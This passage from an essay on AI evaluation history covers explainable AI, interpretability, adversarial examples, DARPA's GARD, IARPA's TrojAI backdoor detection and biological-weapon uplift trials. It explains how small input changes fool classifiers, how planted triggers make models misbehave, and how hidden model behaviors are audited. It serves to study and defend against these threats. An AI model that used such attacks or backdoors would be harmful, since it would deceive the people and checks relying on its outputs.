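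This difference matters when a company uses the results to choose between models. The numbers below are invented and based on a million ordinary conversations and 1,000 attacks a day.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 40% | 5% |
| Ordinary conversations that do harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful results from attacks, per day | 400 | 50 |
| Harmful results from ordinary use, per day | 10 | 1,000 |
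| Total per day | 410 | 1,050 |

A red team would prefer Model B, even though it does more than twice as much harm in total. The company might still be right to choose B if a successful attack could be far worse than an ordinary mistake, but it would need more than the first row of the table to decide sensibly.

Red teams can therefore test for harm to ordinary users even when they assume an attacker, but the claim that this assumption hides such harm is mostly right about how often it occurs. A hostile search can quickly show that a failure is possible. A tester who imitates a person with an eating disorder might find a dangerous flaw in the meal planner within minutes, whereas a random sample of users might take thousands of conversations to reveal it. But the number of failures that determined people can provoke is a poor guide to how many other users will encounter.

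Other methods can measure harm without an attacker. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe an early test in which language models continued 100,000 passages of web text and a program scored the results for toxicity. They also cite research in which models were given text in African American English and in Standard American English, and assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. As with the hiring software that ranks older applicants too low, the bias appeared only in a comparison of many answers.

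Besides red teaming, NIST's program included field tests in which people used the same applications as they normally would. To check the critics' claim directly, researchers could give the transcripts from both groups to the same judges, without saying which group each came from, and count the kinds of harm that turned up in ordinary use but that no attacker had found.

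## Explainable AI, from an Army training game to interpretability

A red team can show that a system misbehaves without finding out why. Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make an AI system's decisions understandable to its users, and the Army and DARPA funded some of its best-known work. AI companies now fund interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of neural networks. There is little evidence that one field grew out of the other, although their names suggest it.

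### Simulated soldiers that answer questions

The abbreviation XAI goes back at least to Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that the University of Southern California and a commercial game studio developed for the Army to train infantry captains. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game. The player commands about 120 soldiers in city fighting and gives orders to platoons. The software breaks each order into smaller and smaller tasks. An order to clear a building, for example, sends one squad to secure the perimeter and others to assault the building floor by floor and room by room. A captain watching a single soldier might no longer recognize the original order. Players could conclude that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

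After each mission, the player and an instructor held an after-action review, the Army's usual discussion of an exercise. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring* (Lane, Core and colleagues) quotes the Army's definition of it as a review that lets soldiers "discover for themselves what happened during the training and why." After a live exercise, an officer can question the soldiers who took part. As a substitute, the game recorded thousands of events per mission and let the player click on a soldier during the replay and choose a question from a menu. If the player chose "What is the platoon's mission?", the soldier might answer "2nd platoon's mission is clear building" and then name the two steps, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building.

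The soldier could not explain why the perimeter came first, because the software stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. An early version also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and also because the answers revealed behavior that departed from Army doctrine. Such answers might have confused a trainee, but they would have been very useful to someone checking the software for mistakes. In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60 percent of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the evaluation did not test the explanations separately.

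Military training gave researchers a reason to build programs that explain themselves, but the idea came from medicine, as van Lent and colleagues acknowledge. The developers of Mycin, a 1970s expert system for diagnosing illnesses, added explanations because they realized doctors would not accept its conclusions on faith. The game's designers also drew on Debrief, a 1994 system that let simulated pilots justify their decisions after a mission.

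### DARPA's program

DARPA began planning a much larger program in 2015. Neural networks were becoming very accurate, but they were harder to understand than older rule-based systems, which could at least list their steps. The program's first manager, David Gunning (2016), presented two problem areas to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, data analysis and autonomy. The research ran from May 2017 to 2021.

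In the first area, software searches large collections of video and other data and recommends items, such as a clip of two trucks at a loading site, to an intelligence analyst, who must decide which to report. In the second, an operator sends out an autonomous vehicle and must decide which later missions to trust it with. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, imagine the vehicle explaining its behavior in an after-action review, as the Army's simulated soldiers had.

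Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led by a Florida institute, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. Some teams changed neural networks to learn features people could name, while others used models that are easier to follow. A third approach was to treat a trained network as a black box, vary its input, and infer a simpler model that behaved roughly the same way.

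Gunning and Aha argued that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. Their framework had five kinds of measure:

| Measure | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the user find the explanation clear and useful? |
| Understanding | Can the user predict what the system will do in a new situation? |
| Task performance | Does the user do the job better? |
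| Trust | Does the user know when to rely on the system and when not to? |
| Correction | Can the user find and fix the system's errors? (Extra credit) |

The researchers were to compare people who received full explanations, partial ones or none, and to include an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The ordinary system was needed because a model redesigned to be understandable might be less accurate, and its explanations might not make up for the loss. The trust measure covered both automation bias and the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

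### What the user studies found

One of the program's teams, at Oregon State University, ran several studies with games. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which 124 people watched an AI agent control a tank that had to attack one of four areas. Before each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice. One group got no explanations. Another saw a saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen the agent's decision depended on most. A third saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, and a fourth saw both the map and the bars.

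At the end, participants described how they thought the agent worked. Only those who had seen both kinds of explanation did significantly better than those who had seen none. The reward bars helped with predictions more than the saliency map did, but success varied greatly from one decision to the next. There was no evidence that any group improved with practice.

The researchers then adapted the Army's after-action review. Users said what they thought the agent should do, watched what it did, described why it had done so, and suggested changes. In a later experiment with a different game, two groups saw the same explanations, but only one followed this procedure. Its members averaged 13.2 problem reports each, compared with 6.3 in the other group. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, so the procedure's repeated questions did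 more than prompt them to write more.

This method has a documented military lineage. The Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s, and Dodge and colleagues cite the same 1999 study of it by Morrison and Meliza that van Lent and colleagues cited in 2004. The shared citation does not prove that the Oregon team got the idea from the Army's game, but in their paper they name the DARPA grant that funded the work and thank Gunning and his successor, Matt Turek. The method inherited from the military also improved the search for the machine's errors.

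Across the program, about 12,700 people took part in user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, many through online services. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong.

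In one study, radiologists looked at chest scans along with examples showing how an algorithm decided whether a patient had a collapsed lung. They predicted the algorithm's answer more accurately than they diagnosed the condition. This was a success by the program's measure of understanding, but patients need their doctors to make the correct diagnosis.

Looking back in 2021, the program's managers reported other mixed results. They had planned to test the teams on common problems, somewhat as DARPA had done with speech recognition, but decided they would learn more from a wider variety of problems. That made sense for a new field, but it made the teams' results harder to compare. The psychologists were supposed to produce a working computer model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too ambitious and they delivered a descriptive account instead.

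The managers had also assumed that a more explainable system would usually be less accurate, and they found some evidence against this. In Turek's example, researchers used a technique originally meant for explanations to check whether an image classifier was using the right details. The classifier's accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

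### The operator's question and the researcher's

Interpretability researchers at AI companies usually ask a different question. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2021 statement of the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Researchers in this field try to reverse engineer a network, much as a programmer might turn a finished program back into readable source code. They hope to explain harmful behavior and perhaps anticipate it in future models.

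DARPA asked whether an operator could use a system well. An operator mainly needs an explanation that leads to good decisions. A rule of thumb can be enough, such as that the software is unreliable in fog, even if the operator has no idea what happens inside the network. A company researcher mainly needs the explanation to be true of the network, and might trace exactly how it recognizes fog but still have nothing useful to tell the operator.

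Both can be misled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose settings are random and which have therefore learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The problem affects methods that identify the most important parts of an input, such as saliency maps, and newer tools for separating a network's internal features. A survey of user satisfaction would not detect such an error, but DARPA's test of whether users could predict a system's behavior had a better chance.

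### Descent or common ancestors

Some of DARPA's teams did look inside neural networks. A team led by Raytheon BBN, successor to the company that had competed in the speech tests, included researchers from MIT and matched individual neurons with concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then generate explanations, such as that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Charles River Analytics, another contractor, searched for concepts inside a network, then removed them to see what changed. Both approaches resemble interpretability methods used in 2026.

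DARPA did not originate this work, however. Gunning and Aha write that techniques for linking concepts to parts of a network already existed when the agency planned the program, and the BBN team relied on research from 2015. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites some of the same early work, listing studies of neurons from 2012 onward as predecessors. One, from 2014, visualized what the layers of an image network respond to, an approach DARPA had also taken as a starting point. Another, published by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, the year the program began, matched neurons with concepts in a way that DARPA's teams also used.

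Company interpretability research therefore seems more likely to share academic origins with DARPA's program than to have grown out of it. The program may still have helped by supporting academics who stayed in the field. Bau, for example, has since written with researchers from Goodfire and other companies. But a citation or joint paper shows only that two groups were in contact, not that one got its questions from the other. If an early interpretability paper from OpenAI or Anthropic had an acknowledgment like the Oregon team's, that would be much better evidence of influence.

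### Single neurons in late 2026

For several years, many researchers thought studying neurons one at a time would teach them little. The best-known reason was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that network.

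Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original research at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this had mostly been a mistake. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In language models, a neuron can start by detecting one thing and later detect related things too. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and eventually "do it yourself."

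Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The difference is not a direct measure of progress, because the models and tools changed too, and the newer figure depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

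Anthropic published partial support in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since it allows a neuron to contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

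Even if individual neurons are readable, a network may not be, because it has so many of them. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the part of a model they tested, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed more neurons for each piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

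Other researchers remain skeptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings is understood. This does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because someone could know what most of a machine's parts do without being able to explain what they do together.

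Even incomplete knowledge of neurons can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that extra training had given a model. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide that knowledge. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and now focuses more on detecting misbehavior that a model's written reasoning does not reveal and on finding its causes.

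This brings interpretability somewhat closer to DARPA's question, because the work now has an immediate user, a safety investigator at the company. The Oregon team's design, with planted flaws to find, would suit that investigator well.

### The refused applicant

A person whom a bank turns down for a loan is neither an operator nor a safety investigator. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) gives doctors and judges as civilian examples of people who need explanations, and says "the person assuming responsibility must have full visibility" into the decision. It mentions the patient and the defendant only as people affected by the decision. In 2021 Turek divided the audience for explanations into developers, end users, and policymakers or regulators. Loan applicants are not among these audiences, although finance is on the list of uses.

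Suppose a bank's software rejects applicants with debts above $6,000. Its records show that one applicant owes $14,000, but $9,000 of that is owed by someone else with the same name. With the correct debt of $5,000, the software would approve the loan. The loan officer sees the explanation that the debt is too high. This explanation accurately describes how the software reached its decision, and the officer could score perfectly on a test of understanding. The applicant would immediately know the figure was wrong, but only if the bank disclosed it.

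A neuron-by-neuron account would not help this applicant either, because it would describe how the network processed the wrong number. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to see the data and reach someone with the authority to correct it. DARPA's framework included error correction as extra credit, but the corrections were made by the system's user, not by the person affected by the decision.

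Military sponsorship does not fully explain this gap. Mycin's explanations were for doctors, who had to decide whether to use it, and a bank buying software will likewise think first of its own staff. The different rule in civilian lending came from legislation. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled Americans to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. DARPA's managers also recognized in 2021 that a doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

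DARPA's choice of problems still made it easy to overlook the people affected by a system's decisions. An intelligence agency has good reason not to tell the people in its videos how its software selects them, so a research team working on that task had no reason to write explanations for them. A bank has much less reason for secrecy, but if it adopts a tool built for analysts, it will have to add explanations for applicants itself.

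## Attack and defense research on neural networks

A bank's software can receive a wrong debt figure by accident, but someone could also supply false data on purpose to get the answer they want. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system fail. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes an ordinary picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks did not come from a weapons program, although the name sounds military and American defense agencies later funded research on the subject.

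### The discovery in deep networks

In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) reported that small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The seven researchers, who worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, wanted to understand what networks learn. The paper also argued that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, a view close to the one Cammarata disputed in 2026.

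Researchers took pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would make AlexNet choose that label. In one set, AlexNet labeled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Random changes did far less damage than designed ones. Designed distortions averaging 0.058 made one small network misread every handwritten digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent of the digits. Some of the altered digits also fooled separately trained networks, even those trained on different images of digits, so an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

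Computer security researchers already knew about hostile inputs, because senders of spam and malware had been disguising their work for years. The idea of an attacker who chooses the input therefore had a civilian history before DARPA started a program on it. But most research on small changes to images that fool neural networks developed without much contact with this earlier security work.

### The worst case and the typical case

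Researchers usually state the attacker's problem as

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and δ is the change. The loss L measures how wrong the system's answer is. The bound ε limits the size of the change, often by limiting how much any one pixel can change. The attacker looks for the δ within that bound that maximizes L.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a network's output. The problem appears even in a linear classifier, which only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It had previously been attributed to the extreme complexity of deep networks.

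Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. To raise the output, the attacker increases every input with a positive weight and decreases every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.001, and they all push the same way:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is

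√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

Suppose the classifier reports a pedestrian whenever its output is above 0, and a picture scores 0.5. An attacker can make the classifier miss the pedestrian with half of the permitted change. The chance that a random change of the full permitted size would do the same is less than 1 in 10⁵⁴. For the same classifier, an engineer who expects only random noise can ignore this failure, but one who expects a capable attacker has to assume it will happen.

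The gap between the worst shift and the typical one grows with the number of inputs. If all the weights are the same size, the worst shift for n inputs is √n times the typical one. That is about 32 times for 1,000 inputs and nearly 390 times for a 224-by-224-pixel color image, which has about 150,000 inputs.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack calculates which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. One digit-reading network misread 89.4 percent of the altered images. When they trained the network on such examples too, the error rate on new ones fell to 17.9 percent. Training with random changes of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent, since random changes do little to expose the network's weakness.

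### An attacker with odd habits

By 2018 many papers were proposing defenses against small changes to a model's inputs and presenting them as security measures. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and three colleagues objected that these papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. Four of the five researchers worked at Google.

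In the standard game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only by a small amount. Gilmer and his co-authors found these rules in well over fifty papers, but could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match may crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch instead of altering a given picture.

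Researchers' favorite example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down, and for pedestrians wearing T-shirts printed with road signs.

Gilmer and colleagues also described an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the system gets one wrong. If a defense against small changes raises the error rate on ordinary pictures from 2 to 5 percent, the attacker would need an average of 20 tries instead of 50. Several published defenses did raise this error rate, so they made the attack easier.

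Even the best defense could depend heavily on which changes an attacker was allowed to make. One defense for networks that read handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes to the images. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across each digit in a random direction, leaving it readable, and typically found an error within six tries. Another attack, which altered only the background, succeeded every time.

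The reported scores were also unreliable. The true worst case is usually too hard to compute, so researchers run a particular attack and report how well the defense resists it. By 2018 other researchers had used better attacks to show that 18 proposed defenses were weaker than their inventors had reported.

### Whether the worst case reveals something general

Ian Goodfellow, who had helped discover the effect, co-wrote this criticism but disagreed with parts of it. He argued that research on small changes can reveal basic shortcomings of neural networks, even if no attacker would follow the standard rules. He also thought that the number of errors mattered less for security than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other systems.

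Goodfellow wanted designers to consider how often an attacker would be present. A defense might lower accuracy by 3 percentage points on ordinary pictures but raise it by 40 on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, that defense breaks even when attackers supply 3 of every 43 pictures, or about 7 percent. In a real comparison he cited, the break-even share was 7.1 percent. A spam filter might easily face attacks at that rate, but a program that sorts holiday photographs probably would not.

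Later work supported the claim that worst-case errors reflect a general weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Gilmer and colleagues presented evidence that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon." They suggested also testing proposed defenses on noisy images.

The linear classifier shows how errors in noise and adversarial weakness are connected. If random changes of 0.01 cause an error 1 percent of the time, the picture's score must be only about 0.07 above the threshold. An attacker could then cause the error by changing each input by about 0.0007, a fourteenth of the size of the noise. Even if engineers improved the classifier until noise caused only one error in a million, the attacker would need changes only about a seventh as large as the noise. Errors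 in noise are therefore a sign of adversarial weakness, but a system can become very reliable in noise and still be easy to attack.

A defense against one attack does not necessarily fix the general weakness. Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors had intended small changes to inputs as an easy practice problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. The 2018 paper acknowledged that the best solutions so far had not carried over to other kinds of attack.

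### GARD and its tools

DARPA entered the field in February 2019 with a call for proposals for a four-year program, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). The Pentagon had already been criticizing deep learning's fragility in grant calls for two years. GARD was to develop theory, defenses that worked against broad classes of attack, and a shared way to test those defenses. It covered sound and video as well as images, and physical attacks such as stickers as well as changes to digital files.

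Some of Gilmer's concerns also appeared in the call. It criticized robustness tests for often using simplistic measures with little relevance to security, and required a specific threat model for each test. Yet DARPA (2019) announced the program with the example of a car that reads the altered stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit.

GARD had two main scores, both based on a system's accuracy in four conditions. Suppose it gets 90 percent right when nobody attacks, 10 percent under attack without a defense, 30 percent with an existing defense, and 70 percent with a new one. The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 points that the attack took away:

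recovery = (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75

It also recovers three times as much as the existing defense:

improvement = (70 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 3

By the end of the program, DARPA wanted recovery above 0.95 for every kind of input, along with a threefold improvement over existing defenses for images and a hundredfold improvement for audio and video. The hundredfold target was possible only if existing defenses were nearly useless, because with 80 points to recover, a new defense can be 100 times as good as the old one only if the old one recovers less than one point.

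Neither score includes the new system's accuracy when nobody attacks. A defense that lowered that accuracy from 90 to 75 percent would get the same two scores, although ordinary users would see many more mistakes. The call listed other measures, such as computing requirements and false alarms, but the numerical targets used only these two scores.

GARD also excluded general robustness to noise because, according to the call, inputs too improbable to worry about in ordinary noise "may be reliably produced by an attacker." The military sponsor set aside an ordinary failure because it was concerned with an enemy. This reasoning is sound for a program about deception, and a bank worried about fraud could use it too. The call also ruled out attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets, so the research was less closely tied to weapons than its military sponsorship might suggest.

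The program's most visible product was a set of free tools, which DARPA (2021) released in December 2021:

- **Armory** lets researchers run the same attacks against different defenses and repeat the results.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox** supplies many of the attacks. It began outside GARD, which then helped to develop it.
- **APRICOT** is a dataset for studying printed patches that fool systems for detecting objects.
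- **Google's self-study collection** contains defenses with known flaws, so that researchers can practice finding them.

Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared this openness to cryptography, where experts publish their methods so that others can try to break them. The self-study collection addressed inflated scores by showing people how to attack a defense properly before they trusted their own.

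By March 2024, DARPA had given some tools from its GARD program to the Pentagon's central AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran it, said the program had built state-of-the-art defenses. The program's public page, DARPA's *GARD*, describes the tools but gives no scores against the original targets.

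### Triggers hidden in a model

An attacker who can interfere with a model before its owner receives it can also plant a trojan, or backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. For example, someone could corrupt the training data of a program that detects computer break-ins so that the program ignores any traffic carrying a certain pattern. Ordinary tests would probably miss the trojan because they would not include the trigger.

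IARPA announced its TrojAI program in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The original goal was to detect trojans in finished models, since intelligence agencies and companies often use models whose training they did not control. A second phase, from 2022, added attempts to remove the trojans. NIST ran a public leaderboard and tested the detectors on hidden data, much as it had once tested speech recognition systems for DARPA.

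*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main ways to detect a trojan. Weight analysis checks a model's internal numbers for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when similar models are available for comparison, but the signs become too faint to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input pattern that sets off the bad behavior. It takes much more computing, but was arguably the most successful method in the program's competitions.

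The search also turned up "natural" trojans that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows mainly on grass may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate trigger. A detector's alarm is therefore not proof of sabotage, but methods developed to catch saboteurs can also find ordinary training mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix safety flaws.

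The removal methods that TrojAI's teams tried can reduce the threat from trojans, but defenders cannot be sure a model is clean afterward. Detectors for one kind of AI often failed on another. Language models are especially difficult because they have so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-word sequences, and a trigger could also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The final report calls these models a "security crisis." That is strong language from people whose program studied the threat, but the program's detection results give some grounds for concern.

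### SABER and AIQ

In March 2025, DARPA announced its next program on attacks, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which addressed a gap in earlier research. In the announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The program's page, *SABER*, adds that nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings and calls the real risk to battlefield systems "largely unknown."

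SABER is meant to create an exemplary red team for military AI and have it attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model." An enemy might tamper with a sensor, a data link or the surroundings rather than attack the model itself.

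The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for exercises with ground vehicles, then repeats the exercises with drones. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the program lasts 24 months, so it cannot finish before mid-2027. DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and puts the focus on discriminative AI, meaning systems that classify or recognize things. Bastian thought industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning in military equipment.

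DARPA (2024) announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) in May 2024 to find mathematics that could guarantee how well generative AI will perform, whether or not anyone attacks it. DARPA awarded SRI International a contract in May 2025 (SAM Daily, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, 2025). The software company Kitware leads the testing, and its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* lists medicine and manufacturing among the intended uses alongside defense.

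AIQ's manager, Patrick Shafto, gave a keynote on the first year's progress at a 2026 machine learning conference. The abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, says there is essentially no way at present to guarantee or even predict how a model will perform in use. It mentions promising directions but gives no results. Any guarantee will depend on its assumptions, and one about average accuracy would be little evidence of how a model performs against a determined attacker.

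### Attention to attacks and to ordinary change

The data a system receives can change without an enemy causing it, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, snow covers a road, or customers start using a new slang word. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around in a picture sometimes made a detection program miss other objects. Such changes can harm a large number of people through many small errors.

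People who work on attacks say the subject gets too little attention. In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, said that less than 1 percent of the money going into AI addressed its security weaknesses (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). DARPA writes on its SABER page that much work has dealt with natural changes in data, while the danger from attacks in the field remains unmeasured. Both had reasons to stress the shortage, since Matheny had run the agency that began TrojAI and DARPA was justifying a new program.

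Their claims and Gilmer's criticism can both be true because they concern shares of different totals. Research on attacks can receive a tiny share of all AI spending, most of which goes into making products work, and still occupy too many of the researchers who study robustness. None of these sources compares the attention each kind of failure receives with the harm it causes.

DARPA probably did not cause the interest in small changes, because the fifty-odd papers that used the standard rules appeared before its GARD program began. Some of the researchers may have had other defense grants, however. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the interest: clear rules and a single number make it easy to write the next paper. Speech researchers kept counting wrong words for similar reasons.

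DARPA has also funded work on ordinary changes in a system's operating conditions. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists GARD alongside Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a DARPA program on how a system could recognize the conditions in which its performance will change. A vehicle that can recognize that it drives badly in fog could slow down or request help, whatever caused the poor visibility.

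Testing a defense on noisy pictures, as Gilmer proposed in 2019, would be a quick way to look for weakness to both attacks and ordinary changes, because it requires no search for the worst case. But it would not cover every ordinary change. A hospital's new scanner might make every image slightly brighter and sharper, which is neither random noise nor an attack, so the hospital would have to test the software on images from that scanner.

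## Weapons risk and national-security testing of AI models

DARPA's programs tried to protect AI systems from attackers. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models also test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or an attack with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These categories of danger come from diplomacy and defense policy, although companies now run many of the tests.

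### Treaties and export lists

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable effects. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. A 1972 convention banned biological weapons, and a 1993 convention banned chemical weapons. Military planners group these dangers as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), an abbreviation AI companies have adopted.

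Export controls apply to companies that might sell the ingredients for weapons. The Australia Group, which governments formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, keeps common lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment whose export its members agree to license. Many of these goods are "dual-use," meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology, added certain tools for breaking into computers to its control lists.

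President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought this vocabulary into AI policy. It covered "dual-use foundation models," which it defined partly by whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then companies had written similar categories into their own policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, a month before the order, and eleven other companies followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They add that these policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

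Export officials can stop a shipment, but a model supplies knowledge, much of which is already public. Testers therefore try to measure "uplift," the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it.

Biological risk usually gets the most attention. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons: a virus could spread far beyond its first victims, and standard kits and cheaper synthetic DNA have removed some practical obstacles. Every safety framework that leading developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

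### Inside an uplift trial

In Anthropic's trials of its Claude models, for example, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison group could use only basic internet resources. The other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so the trial measured what the model could do without its usual restrictions. Outside graders scored each plan against a detailed rubric, and Anthropic also counted critical failures in the plans.

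Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the comparison group and had far fewer critical failures. Anthropic decided it could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. These included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous information.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the current threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The policy does not specify a test score that would count as significant help. A fixed score would be easier for outsiders to check, but it could become misleading as tests and models change.

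Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks often need no human participants, because the model can attack a practice network by itself. As in the tiger team exercises of the 1970s, the result is whether the attacker gets in.

### From written plans to laboratory work

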